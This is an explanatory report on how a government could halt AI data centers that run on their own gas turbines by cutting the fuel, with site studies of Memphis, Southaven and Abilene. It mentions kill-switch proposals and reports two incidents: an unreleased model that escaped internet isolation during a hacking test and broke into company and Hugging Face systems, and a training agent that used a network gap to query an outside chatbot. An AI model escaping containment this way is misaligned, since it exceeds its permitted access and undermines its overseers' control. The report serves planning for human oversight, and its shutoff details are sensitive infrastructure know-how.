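# Cutting the natural gas supply to on-site power plants at AI data centers

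## What is on-site gas power at an AI campus, and why might a government want to cut its fuel?

An AI data center is a building or campus of buildings full of specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest campuses use as much electricity as a big city, and a growing number generate it themselves by burning natural gas on site. The industry calls this behind-the-meter generation, meaning power made on the customer's side of the utility meter and used on site, with or without a grid connection. A campus with its own power plant can keep computing when it loses grid power, whether a storm took the grid down or a government ordered the utility to disconnect the site. To stop such a campus without entering it, a government would have to interrupt its gas supply.

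### Off-grid, hybrid and backup plants

The meter measures electricity where a customer's wires meet the grid's. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis complain that people use "off-grid", "islanded", "co-located" and "microgrid" more or less interchangeably. They instead sort sites by how they connect to the grid, which is also the distinction that matters when cutting off a site's gas.

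An off-grid campus has no working grid connection, so its own generators supply all its power. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is off-grid. It has 1.4 gigawatts (GW) of computing equipment and more than five hundred gas engines of 4.25 megawatts (MW) each, which together can generate over 2.1 GW. The extra capacity presumably powers cooling and allows for spare engines.

A hybrid campus can draw on its own plant and on the grid at once (engineers say "grid-parallel"). Here the size of the grid connection decides almost everything. Holbrook and colleagues sketch three versions of a 1,000 MW data center, and it is easy to work out what each would lose if its gas stopped while it ran at full load:

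| On-site gas plant | Most it may import from the grid | Effect of losing the gas |
|---|---|---|
| 250 MW | 1,000 MW | None: the grid can carry the whole site |
| 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | None, once the grid takes over |
| 1,200 MW | 250 MW | At least 750 MW of load has to stop |

So a government that wanted to stop a hybrid campus would need to both cut off its gas and disconnect it from the grid. For the cases in the first two rows, cutting off the gas alone would achieve nothing.

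In the last arrangement, the traditional one, the grid supplies the data center and the generators are for emergencies. When the grid fails, batteries respond first and the backup generators start a few seconds later, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage. Cutting grid power therefore does not stop this kind of site either, at least while its generators have fuel.

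Sites also change arrangements over time. Many developers use on-site gas power until the utility connects them to the grid, then keep the generators as backup. xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, did this. Others start off-grid and plan to add a grid connection later as backup. Anyone planning a cut-off would have to know which arrangement a campus was using at the time.

### Why developers choose gas

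AI companies build gas plants on site mainly because it is faster than waiting for the grid. Connecting a large data center to the grid takes years, and building new generation for the grid can easily take more than five. Holbrook and colleagues estimate the cost of a power plant for an off-grid data center with 1 GW of computing equipment at about $5 billion, and the revenue from selling access to AI models at up to $100 billion per gigawatt per year, so the plant would pay for itself in about 20 days. That revenue figure looks generous, and SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to this industry. But at a tenth of the revenue, with the same margins, the plant would still pay for itself in about seven months.

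Campuses use gas in particular because it is plentiful and cheap in the United States, and because turbines and engines handle short circuits better than solar panels and batteries do. A circuit breaker detects a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. On the grid, other power stations supply that surge, but an off-grid campus has to supply its own. Turbines and engines deliver five to ten times their normal current into a short circuit. Solar panels and batteries feed the site through electronics that limit them to at most about twice their normal current, which may be too little to trip an ordinary breaker.

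By May 2026, S&P Global's energy researchers had tracked 130 North American data center projects with planned on-site generation (DiChristopher and Staines, 2026). More than 80% of the announced generation would burn natural gas. The projects add up to about 186 GW of data center capacity, but nobody knows how many of them will be finished. The researchers forecast that on-site plants will serve only 22 to 32 GW of data center demand by 2030, or 26% of the new capacity they expect in North America.

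Holbrook and colleagues count equipment orders rather than announcements, and find 75 GW of binding orders, about 20 GW of which buyers placed in the second quarter of 2026. Far less capacity is running today, and they expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of US computing equipment by the end of 2026. A gas cut-off would therefore affect only a handful of campuses at present, though these include some of the leading AI companies' most important sites.

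### From the well to the turbine

Gas from a well is mixed with water and heavier hydrocarbons. Small gathering pipes take it to a processing plant, which cleans it and sends it into a main pipeline, where compressors push it across the country. Under the Natural Gas Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate pipelines, which carry gas in interstate commerce. Intrastate pipelines operate within one state, which is their main regulator.

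Data centers are rarely right next to a main gas pipeline. A branch pipe, called a lateral, carries gas from the main line to one customer or area. It joins the main line at a tap, which has a valve. In western Pennsylvania, for example, National Fuel Gas Supply is building a lateral from its Line N to a former coal plant that will burn gas to power data centers. Some campuses buy from a local gas utility instead. One Gas has agreed to supply an Oklahoma data center with 20 million cubic feet a day for its primary power, mostly through its existing pipes.

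At the end of the lateral, a meter measures how much gas the customer takes. The gas then enters the campus's own piping, where a booster compressor raises its pressure if it is too low for the turbine. The turbine mixes the gas with compressed air and burns it, and the hot exhaust spins a shaft that drives a generator.

Firm service is gas transport that the pipeline company must provide except in narrowly defined circumstances. A firm contract sets a maximum daily quantity and the points where gas enters and leaves the pipeline. Interruptible service is cheaper, but the company may reduce the customer's deliveries when pipeline space runs short. A curtailment is an ordered or tariff-based reduction in deliveries, usually during a shortage.

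The other term is line pack, the gas held under pressure inside the pipe. Larry Larsen, chief operating officer of the pipeline company Williams, told investors that because gas compresses, pipelines have "tremendous storage capacity". Williams is selling that storage to a data center in the Northeast as a replacement for diesel backup. Line pack also keeps gas flowing for a time after somebody closes the supply. Some power suppliers also truck compressed gas to sites whose pipeline is not ready.

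### The machines

Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to generate electricity. Each produces 30 to 115 MW and can ramp up in five to eight minutes. Industrial gas turbines are heavier, designed for use on the ground, and produce tens of megawatts each. Gas engines burn fuel in cylinders to drive pistons, as a truck engine does, and produce 0.5 to 20 MW each. Many developers have turned to them because turbine makers are sold out past 2030. Fuel cells generate electricity through a chemical reaction rather than combustion, which makes air permits easier to get.

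Fuel cells usually need natural gas too. In April 2026 the developer of Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico dropped its turbine design and refiled with fuel cells, but the campus is still waiting for the same gas pipeline. A government that closed that pipeline would cut off the fuel under either design.

### How much gas a campus burns

The figure that links electricity to fuel is the heat rate: the fuel energy, in British thermal units (Btu), that a generator burns to make one kilowatt-hour (kWh). The gas trade counts in millions of Btu, which it writes as MMBtu or calls dekatherms (Dth). One MMBtu is roughly the energy in 1,000 cubic feet of gas. The daily fuel need is then

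**MMBtu per day = MW × 24 × heat rate ÷ 1,000**

Multiplying megawatts by 24 hours gives megawatt-hours. Dividing by 1,000 accounts for the 1,000 kWh in each megawatt-hour and the million Btu in each MMBtu.

A gas turbine that does not reuse its exhaust heat has a heat rate of roughly 10,000 Btu per kWh. At that rate, a plant generating 360 MW produces 360 × 24 = 8,640 megawatt-hours a day and burns 86,400 MMBtu (one MMBtu per second), or about 86 million cubic feet of gas.

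More efficient machines need less gas for the same output. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that 150 million cubic feet a day, the amount the pipeline company Energy Transfer has contracted to deliver to the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas, would run about 750 MW of gas engines. Working backwards through the formula gives a heat rate of about 8,300 Btu per kWh. The formula can also be used to roughly estimate a campus's size from any gas contract. DiChristopher and Staines describe a planned Pennsylvania data center whose developer expects to need more than 100,000 Dth a day within three to five years. An supply of 100,000 Dth a day is enough for 420 to 500 MW, depending on the machines.

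The megawatts in the formula are the plant's output at the time, which can be well below its installed capacity. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) models an off-grid data center where eight turbines, each rated at 40 megavolt-amperes, can meet the peak load and two more help keep the frequency steady. The turbines' output rises and falls with the AI training work, so all ten together burn roughly as much fuel as eight would at the peak, and less the rest of the time.

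### When a government might want the gas closed

A government might decide that the computing at a particular campus has to stop, for example because a model there is attacking other people's computers or because a company is training a system that the government has forbidden. The obvious first step is to tell the operator to stop, which is by far the fastest method if the operator obeys.

Two OpenAI publications describe what obedience could look like. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, covers the company's safeguards from training through release. A companion page, *Control Room*, describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model is producing output. When someone decides to stop or pause a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds, and it is built to stop the output even if Control Room itself goes down. The power stays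 on, and other jobs can continue.

Those 35 seconds start at the decision to stop, and reaching that decision can take much longer. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes an incident on September 20, 2026, when an AI agent in training found a gap in its network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. Although the company wanted to stop the job, it took another two and a half hours to do so.

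An operator might also refuse to shut down. If its revenue is as large as SemiAnalysis estimates, it would have a strong financial reason to fight a shutdown in court. Or the operator might have lost control of its own systems, in which case a stop command sent through them may not work. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in July 2026, though it kept its ability to switch things off. During a test of hacking ability, one of its unreleased models got around the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI began to treat this as a security incident on July 5, a day after an internal service that the model had been misusing became unstable and stopped. A government planning for a more serious loss of control would want a method that does not depend on the operator's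 software or cooperation.

Several published proposals for halting AI reach for the power supply at this point, mostly in a line or two:

- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is the most explicit. It lists unplugging a data center "from its primary and backup power supply" as a form of emergency chip shutdown, and notes that checking this from outside takes some knowledge of the site's own generation. But the setting is an operator that wants to prove its chips are idle.
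- Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, catalogue dozens of possible measures, including kill switches for chips. An appendix deals with emergency shutdown. They regard stopping AI that is confined to data centers as technically fairly simple, and leave shutting down the grid as a topic for research. No entry in the main catalogue deals with a site's own power plant.
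- Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, has states powering off or disconnecting their own chips as a last resort, with inspectors from rival states looking on. Barnett also lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Private power plants are not among them, though they arguably should be.
- *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) puts power generation and distribution among the things an out-of-control AI would need in order to function at global scale, and some items on its list would be enough on their own to keep it going locally.

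Eleven British members of Parliament backed an amendment in 2026 that would let a minister turn off data centers in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Operators would have to install the shutdown equipment and rehearse its use, and they could challenge an order in the High Court. The government had not endorsed the amendment. This approach also relies on equipment inside the site that the operator maintains.

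The proposals mostly assume that a data center can be cut off from the grid or that its operator will shut it down. Cutting the grid connection would not stop a campus with its own gas plant, so a government would need another method if the operator did not act. Police could enter and open the breakers, which would be quicker than cutting off the gas if nobody resisted. The advantage of targeting the gas is that another company, with no stake in the computing, usually controls most of the supply route outside the campus fence.

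Cutting the gas is still a blunt tool, because it stops everything on the site, including any ordinary computing that hospitals or banks depend on. It could end a training run, or an effort like the 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but it would not stop a copy of the model that had already been moved elsewhere. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few, and that the files of the largest openly available models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

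## How does gas reach the turbines in Memphis, Southaven and Abilene, and who controls the supply?

In Memphis the city's own utility supplies the gas, and in Abilene a private pipeline company does. Southaven has by far the largest of the three turbine plants, but the main public records about it do not name the gas supplier. If the gas stopped, grid power could run possibly all of the computing at Abilene today, about half or more at Memphis, and probably little or none at Southaven.

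xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, runs the Memphis and Southaven sites. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI early in 2026 and now calls its AI arm SpaceXAI, so both names appear in news coverage. Crusoe, a data center developer that used to mine cryptocurrency, is building the Abilene campus, where OpenAI is the end customer.

### Memphis: Colossus 1

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory in an industrial park in South Memphis. It has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. xAI has since moved Grok's training to a newer data center, Colossus 2. In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic, a rival AI company, would pay it $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips across the two sites. So shutting down Colossus 1 might interrupt Anthropic's work more than xAI's.

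The gas comes from Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city utility. MLGW (2025) explained what it provides to xAI in a public update dated May 5 of that year. The old factory already had a 16-inch gas main next to it, and xAI paid for an 8-inch tap to increase its supply. xAI pays the normal commercial rate for the gas it uses, which suggests that MLGW sells the gas as well as carrying it. (Many large industrial customers buy gas from a trader and pay the utility only for delivery.)

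The site seems unlikely to have a second gas feed. MLGW says it is the only provider of natural gas and electricity in Shelby County, which includes Memphis, and its update mentions only one main at the site. MLGW takes gas from interstate pipelines, but nobody would close those to stop one data center, because the rest of the city depends on them.

#### How much generation remains

xAI used to have many more turbines at Colossus 1. It applied in early 2025 for a permit to run 15 permanent ones, and four months later an environmental law group flew over the site and found 35 operating. The county health department then approved the 15. The temporary machines left at around the time that similar ones began to appear in Mississippi.

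If the remaining 15 turbines are about the same size as xAI's first ones at Southaven (13 to 25 MW each), they can generate 195 to 375 MW. At full output, they would burn roughly 47,000 to 90,000 MMBtu of gas a day. They probably burn much less, because the site also has a substantial grid connection.

#### What the grid could carry

In May 2025 the site was receiving 150 MW from the grid, nearly all of it through a new substation that xAI had paid for. xAI had asked for another 150 MW, and a second substation was under construction. MLGW expected to deliver the extra power by that December if its electricity supplier, the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), approved.

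The total request of 300 MW is probably a good guide to how much the site uses. It equals about 1.4 kilowatts for each of the 220,000 chips, which is plausible once servers and cooling are included. On that basis, the first 150 MW could power half the site, and the full 300 MW could power all of it.

Whether xAI got the second half is less clear. *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), a blog post summarizing a July 2026 CNBC film, reports that xAI had meant to run Colossus 1 without grid power, but the data center's load kept damaging the turbines. xAI then returned to the grid after a TVA service upgrade and kept gas units and batteries as backup. This suggests that TVA approved the request, but a blog post about a film is weak evidence. The removal of the temporary turbines doesn't help settle the question, because 150 MW of grid power plus 15 turbines would also cover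 a 300 MW load.

xAI has signed an agreement with TVA and MLGW to reduce its grid use when demand is high. On a very hot afternoon, it would presumably run the turbines harder to make up the difference. Cutting off the gas would therefore have the most effect when the grid was already short of power, and might have no effect on a mild day.

At Colossus 1, unlike the other two sites, a government would have to deal with only one outside company, because MLGW could cut off both the gas and the electricity. MLGW has said that it has no authority over how xAI uses the turbines on xAI's property, but when MLGW may stop delivering gas is a separate question that depends on its legal duties to customers. The city owns MLGW, and the mayor and city council appoint its board. The Tennessee Public Utility Commission enforces pipeline safety rules on its gas system.

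### Southaven: the power plant for Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis, just north of the Mississippi state line, and its main power plant is across the line in Southaven. xAI burns the gas in Mississippi and sends the electricity to Tennessee.

xAI built the plant because the grid could not supply enough power on its timetable. MLGW's update gives an idea of how far there was to go. In May 2025 the Whitehaven building had only a small domestic gas line, and MLGW was studying whether it could provide more. xAI had not made a final request for grid power either, although the two had discussed amounts from 260 MW to 1.1 GW. If MLGW has since enlarged its gas service there, xAI could put turbines on the Tennessee side too, and closing the Mississippi supply would no longer be enough.

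#### The turbines

MZX Tech, a wholly owned subsidiary of xAI, bought the Southaven property in July 2025 and owns and operates the plant, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) in its lawsuit over the plant's lack of an air permit. The first three turbines were on site by August 1, 2025. By early January 2026 there were 27, with a combined capacity of 495 MW. Fourteen were 13 MW each, and the other thirteen were 22 or 25 MW each.

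The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) counted 46 turbines in May 2026, 60 in June and 69 in July. All 69 were temporary, and the plant could by then generate about 1,775 MW, as much as some of the largest power stations in the state.

xAI agreed that month to retire them in stages, starting on August 18, as News From The States reported. It had shut off 11 by the end of August, according to Bennett (2026), in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*. Under the agreement, 13 of the oldest can run until the end of 2026. The 42 that arrived during 2026 can stay into 2027, and the newest of them until July.

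Those 42 turbines are also larger than the first 27. If the first 27 had a capacity of 495 MW, the later 42 must account for about 1,280 MW, or about 30 MW each. So more than 70% of July's temporary capacity could still be there at the start of 2027.

xAI is also building a permanent plant on the same site. It has a permit for 41 turbines totaling about 1,200 MW, and at least 27 were under construction in July. The state permit board upheld the permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10, according to Ireland (2026), *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. By early November, xAI was using eight converted jet engines for a Mississippi data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*. These engines are probably the first of the 41, since they have state permits and the temporary turbines do not.

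At July's full capacity, the plant would burn about 426,000 MMBtu of gas a day, assuming the usual heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh. That is more than 20 times as much as One Gas will deliver to the Oklahoma data center. The 41 permanent turbines would burn about 288,000 MMBtu a day. Actual use is probably lower. A thermal image from October 2025 in the NAACP's complaint shows at least nine of the 18 turbines then on site running.

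#### Who supplies the gas?

A customer this large would normally connect to a main pipeline rather than to the pipes that serve homes and shops, and there is some evidence that xAI did. 512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven* quotes a report by the Daily Memphian, a local newspaper, which obtained a filing in which MZX Tech describes the planned turbines. The plans include equipment to reduce pressure. If that equipment is for the fuel, as seems likely, the gas arrives at a higher pressure than the turbines can use, as one would expect from a main pipeline.

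Duke Energy had a gas power plant at the Southaven site in the early 2000s, which would have needed a large gas connection. MDEQ's *MZX Tech LLC*, the regulator's file on the property, lists the later owners as KGen, BTEC, AP Holdings and finally MZX Tech. MDEQ revoked the old plant's operating permit in 2010. xAI may have reused the old gas connection, but after 15 years it may equally have needed a new one.

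None of these sources identifies the gas supplier. MDEQ's file doesn't name one, and the NAACP lists gas supply lines among the things xAI installed at the plant but doesn't say whose pipeline they connect to. A securities filing describes a partnership between xAI and Solaris Energy Infrastructure, the company that apparently found the turbines for Colossus 1. 512 Pixels' *xAI May Turn to North Mississippi for Powering Second Memphis Site* discusses the filing only as a clue to where the turbines would go.

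The best guess for xAI's gas supplier is Texas Gas Transmission, an interstate pipeline. It supplies a separate power plant that TVA owns in Southaven, according to GridInfo's *TVA Southaven Combined Cycle*, so it already delivers large amounts of gas in the area. But xAI could be buying from another pipeline, or from a local gas utility that built a line for it.

The regulator depends on who supplies the gas. FERC regulates Texas Gas and other interstate pipelines, while the Mississippi Public Service Commission regulates local utilities and intrastate pipelines. A government could quickly identify the supplier by asking xAI or the few companies that operate large pipelines nearby. FERC also requires interstate pipelines to publish a list of their firm customers every quarter, although the listed customer may be a gas trader rather than the power plant.

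#### Two states, and more data centers

The state line makes it harder for either state to act alone. Tennessee has authority over the data center but not over a gas supply in Mississippi. If MLGW refused Colossus 2 grid power, it would make little difference while the Southaven turbines were running. Mississippi has authority over the power plant but seems unlikely to shut it down voluntarily, since its governor, Tate Reeves, has called xAI's expansion there the largest private investment in the state's history.

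The plant will probably also feed more than one data center. In January 2026 xAI announced another in Southaven, called Macrohardrr, which will bring the company's total computing power to nearly 2 GW, according to the Mississippi Governor's Office's *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026). Musk announced two more for the Southaven site in late October, according to Harress's *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (2026). If they all draw on the same plant, cutting off its gas would affect computing in both Tennessee and Mississippi, and a government that objected to one training run could not use the gas supply to stop only that run.

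### Abilene: the Stargate campus

The Abilene campus in Texas is part of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build 10 GW of computing capacity. Crusoe is developing the campus, Oracle leases it, and OpenAI uses the computers. The campus has a planned total of about 1.2 GW, according to *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the energy data firm Cleanview.

The Abilene site has its own gas turbines and a connection to the grid that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs for most of the state. Crusoe has said the site draws mainly on the grid. The turbines total about 360 MW and are a mix of GE Vernova aeroderivative machines and Solar Titan 350s. Crusoe finished building the on-site plant in January 2026, judging by Cleanview's satellite images.

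#### The grid's share

The first 200 MW of the campus began operating in September 2025, four months before the turbines were finished. It must have run mostly or entirely on grid power at first, unless Crusoe had temporary generators there.

The 360 MW of turbines could carry only 30% of the full 1.2 GW load, so the other 840 MW would have to come from somewhere else. Cleanview expects the turbines to help supply power until the full grid connection is ready and then to become backup. In that case, cutting off the gas would not affect the existing campus as long as the grid stayed up. If the grid connection turned out to be smaller, the campus could lose at most that 30%.

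#### The gas contracts

In January 2026 Energy Transfer, which has about 140,000 miles of pipeline in the United States, began delivering gas to "Oracle's data center near Abilene" (Energy Transfer, 2026). The deliveries are the first under several long-term agreements to supply three Oracle data centers, two of them in Texas, with a total of about 900 million cubic feet a day. The company describes these as agreements to supply gas, so it seems to be selling the gas as well as transporting it.

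At full output, the Abilene turbines would use about 86 million cubic feet a day, less than a tenth of that total. Energy Transfer did not give each site's share. An even split would give Abilene 300 million cubic feet a day, enough for about 1,250 MW of turbines, more than three times the capacity there. Either most of the gas is for the other two sites or Oracle has left itself plenty of room to generate more power at Abilene.

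The pipeline company Energy Transfer has a separate agreement with Crusoe to build facilities that will supply a 900 MW expansion. The plant for this expansion may be in Global Energy Monitor's database entry *Longhorn Data Center power station*, which lists a further 1,398 MW of gas turbines at the campus, planned for 2027, and 191 MW of diesel backup. Crusoe owns both, while a campus association owns the existing 360 MW.

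Cleanview suggests that the extra turbines may be for the existing campus. By June 2025 Crusoe had ordered 29 GE Vernova turbines with a capacity of nearly 1 GW, and Cleanview noted that these and the Solar turbines would together roughly match the campus's 1.2 GW. The separate owner and the 2027 date make the expansion look like the more likely use, but some of the new turbines could serve the older buildings too.

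If the new plant is for the expansion, Crusoe may be planning to run the expansion without the grid. The plant's 1,398 MW capacity is about 1.55 times the expansion's 900 MW, close to the ratio of about 1.5 between generating capacity and computing equipment at OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County. A developer with a strong grid connection would have little reason to buy so many spare turbines. If the expansion does run off-grid, cutting off the gas would stop it, except for whatever the diesel backup could support, while the existing campus next to it kept running.

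#### One lateral or two?

After deliveries had begun, Energy Transfer completed a 14-mile lateral from its Hugh Brinson pipeline, which carries gas from West Texas toward Dallas and Fort Worth. The gas that reached the campus in January must have come by another route, presumably another of the company's lines. So the campus probably has at least two connections to Energy Transfer's network, unless the new lateral replaced the original one. The facilities for Crusoe's expansion could add a third connection or extend an existing one.

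Energy Transfer's February announcement did not break down the gas supply by building. Oracle's contract roughly corresponds to the campus where OpenAI is the customer, and Crusoe's to the expansion, but one pipe could supply both.

Whether the expansion has its own pipe would hardly matter to a government that wanted to stop everything at Abilene, because Energy Transfer controls every publicly known route and could close them all. It would matter a lot to a government that wanted to stop only the expansion. If the pipes are separate, Energy Transfer could close the expansion's pipe and leave the other open. If they share a pipe, somebody would have to close the branch to the expansion, which might be inside the campus and under Crusoe's control.

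Hugh Brinson is an intrastate pipeline. Its main regulator is the Railroad Commission of Texas, which, despite its name, oversees the state's oil and gas industry. Energy Transfer also owns interstate pipelines, which FERC regulates, so control over the campus's gas supply depends on which line feeds it as well as which company owns the line.

### Who could close each supply

At all three sites, the turbine operators could shut off the gas with equipment on their own side of the meter. The table lists only parties outside the campus because a government would be trying to act without the operators' cooperation. The last column assumes that the grid connection stays on.

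| Site | Who could physically close the supply | Who regulates that party | Load the grid could carry without the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis (Colossus 1) | MLGW, the city utility | The city of Memphis; the Tennessee Public Utility Commission for pipeline safety | About half with 150 MW of grid power; all of it with 300 MW |
| Southaven (Colossus 2) | An unidentified supplier, possibly Texas Gas Transmission | FERC if it is an interstate pipeline; the Mississippi Public Service Commission if it is an intrastate pipeline or local utility | Probably little or none |
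| Abilene, existing campus | Energy Transfer | The Railroad Commission of Texas for intrastate lines such as Hugh Brinson | At least 70%, and all of it once the full grid connection is ready |
| Abilene, planned expansion | Energy Transfer | The same | Possibly none |

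## How quickly would the turbines stop, and who else would lose gas?

If a pipeline company closed a valve at the campus fence, turbines with no other fuel would probably stop within two minutes. If it instead closed a valve at the far end of a long lateral, the gas left in the pipe would keep them running for half an hour to several hours, depending on how fast they burned it. Neighbors would lose gas only if the company closed a pipe they share with the campus.

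### From a closed valve to a stopped turbine

After the valve closes, the turbines keep drawing gas from the pipe downstream, and the pressure in that pipe falls. They stop well before the pipe is empty because a turbine burns its fuel in compressed air, and the gas can flow in only if its pressure is higher than the air's. Goldstein (1996), in *Small Turbines in Distributed Utility Application*, puts the necessary margin at 75 to 150 pounds per square inch (psi), which covers losses in the pipes and nozzles and leaves room to control the flow.

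*When fuel-gas pressure falls, check transfer logic before buying compression*, by the turbine consultant Luke Williams, describes how one older GE turbine responds to falling gas pressure. The turbine's specification called for at least 270 psig (psi above atmospheric pressure), but its gas supplier was about to lower the line pressure from 320 to 250 psig. As the supply pressure falls, one valve opens wider to hold the pressure steady at a second valve, which also opens wider to keep enough fuel reaching the flame, so the turbine's output barely changes at first. Once the second valve is fully open, output drops, and if the pressure keeps falling, the flame goes out. The protection system then closes the fuel valves and disconnects the generator, which is called a trip.

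The specified minimum was cautious. This turbine could also burn liquid fuel, and the plant reset its controls to switch over at 220 psig instead of 265. The switch worked in a test and took 21 seconds. The engineers had worried that the flame might not last that long, which suggests that little usable gas is left in a plant's own pipes once the pressure falls that low.

A campus with dozens of turbines would not lose them all at once. When one trips, the others have to carry its load, and if they can't, they slow down until protective equipment disconnects them too. An off-grid campus could lose all power this way while some of its turbines still had usable gas. To prevent that, its controls would have to switch off some computers within moments. In *AI Data Centers Time to Power*, a white paper from the turbine maker GE Vernova, Chaaban, Hart and De Simone include both batteries and this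 kind of fast load-shedding in their design for AI campuses.

### How much pressure the machines need

Turbines typically take gas at 200 to 400 psig, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CHP Technologies*, though Power Magazine puts the upper end at 900 psig.

GE Vernova markets its LM2500, an aeroderivative turbine, to data centers. The LM2500 compresses its air to about 18 to 24 times atmospheric pressure, depending on the version. Adding Goldstein's margin gives a minimum gas pressure of very roughly 325 to 490 psig. The other type of turbine at Abilene is the 38 MW Titan 350. Its product page, Solar Turbines' *Titan 350*, lists no fuel pressure. The smaller Titan 250 needs 325 to 500 psig, according to Solar Turbines, and the 350 probably needs at least that much.

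Gas engines need far less pressure than turbines. A Jenbacher J416, a smaller relative of the engines at OpenAI's Shackelford County campus, takes gas at about 1 to 7 psig. A campus that runs on engines could therefore use nearly all the gas left in its lateral after the supply is cut.

Turbomachinery Magazine's *Fuel Gas Requirements for Aeroderivative Gas Turbines* (2013) explains that booster compressors hold the pressure at the turbine constant even when the supply pressure varies. As long as the booster can maintain that pressure, falling pressure in the lateral doesn't affect the turbine. The booster uses some of the plant's electricity and has its own minimum intake pressure.

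Some sites need boosters even in normal operation. Goldstein found that few city gas systems kept their lines above 125 psig, while interstate pipelines ran at 1,200 to 1,300 psig. Colossus 1 gets its gas from a city utility, so it probably has boosters, unless the main beside it runs at unusually high pressure. A campus connected directly to a large pipeline may not need any.

### How long the gas in a lateral would last

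The proposed Green Chile lateral in New Mexico, the pipeline that Oracle's Project Jupiter is waiting for, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), it would be 17.77 miles long and 24 inches in diameter, and could deliver 400,000 Dth a day. Suppose the gas starts at 900 psig and the turbines trip at 500 psig.

- **Volume of the pipe.** 17.77 miles is about 93,800 feet. A pipe two feet across has a cross-section of 3.14 square feet, so the lateral holds about 295,000 cubic feet.
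- **Usable gas.** The pressure falls by 400 psi, or 27.2 atmospheres. For each atmosphere the pipe gives up one pipeful of gas, measured at ordinary pressure. That makes 27.2 × 295,000, or about 8.0 million cubic feet.
- **Time at full flow.** 400,000 Dth is about 400 million cubic feet, so the campus would burn 278,000 cubic feet a minute. The usable gas would last 29 minutes.
- **Time for a 360 MW plant.** A plant the size of the one at Abilene burns about 3.6 million cubic feet an hour at full output. The same gas would last 2.2 hours.

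These figures are slightly low. Natural gas at high pressure is denser than in the simple calculation, which adds about a quarter to the usable gas. The steel wall takes up some of the pipe's 24-inch diameter, which removes about 6%. With both corrections, the lateral has 9.5 million cubic feet of usable gas, enough for 34 minutes at full flow or 2.6 hours for the 360 MW plant. Friction would shorten the 34 minutes a little, because at full flow the pressure at the campus end is lower than the average along the pipe.

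The table uses the corrected figures. The top row assumes that the campus has 1,000 feet of pipe with the same width and pressure as the lateral. Most campus piping would hold less gas.

| Where the valve closes | Lowest usable pressure | Time at full flow | Time for a 360 MW plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the campus, 1,000 feet from the turbines | 500 psig | 22 seconds | Under 2 minutes |
| At the main pipeline, 17.77 miles away | 500 psig | 34 minutes | 2.6 hours |
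| At the main pipeline, with boosters on site | 100 psig | 65 minutes | 5 hours |

Energy Transfer's lateral at Abilene is 14 miles long. If it has the same diameter and pressure as Green Chile, the gas in it would run the existing turbines for about two hours without boosters. At Southaven, the turbines on site in July would burn just over 400,000 Dth a day at full output, so they would empty a lateral like Green Chile in about half an hour.

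The operator could make the gas last longer by switching off computers. At a tenth of its full output, the 360 MW plant could run for about a day on the same gas, if it had turbines small enough to run efficiently at that level. That would leave 36 MW, enough to power many chips, for whatever the operator most wanted to keep running. So if a government is worried about one particular model, an upstream closure might not stop that model first, or even on the same day.

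### Closing the supply farther upstream

Closing a main pipeline would take even longer to stop the turbines. A hundred miles of 42-inch pipe, over the same pressure range, holds enough usable gas to run a 360 MW plant for almost two days. In practice the gas would run out much sooner, because every other customer on that stretch would be using it too. Those customers would all lose their supply along with the campus.

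Stopping deliveries from one pipeline might not shut down the turbines, since some laterals have more than one source. The pipeline company Williams plans a lateral of about 20 miles for its Socrates power project in Ohio. S&P Global reports that it will connect to two interstate pipelines owned by other companies, so gas could still arrive from one if the other stopped delivering. Holbrook and colleagues list independent gas feeds as one way for a campus to guard against a supply failure, so this arrangement may become common.

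The best place to close the supply is usually the last valve outside the campus that the pipeline company or utility controls. Closing it leaves the least gas downstream and affects the fewest other people. A valve at the other end of the lateral is farther from anyone at the campus who might interfere, but the gas left in the pipe could run the turbines for half an hour or more. Closing both valves would combine the advantages.

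The shutoff time also depends on how long it takes to reach the valve. A control room can close some valves remotely within minutes, while others need a crew to drive out. If the meter station needed a crew and the valve at the main pipeline did not, it would make sense to close the pipeline valve first and send the crew anyway.

### What happened in two winter storms

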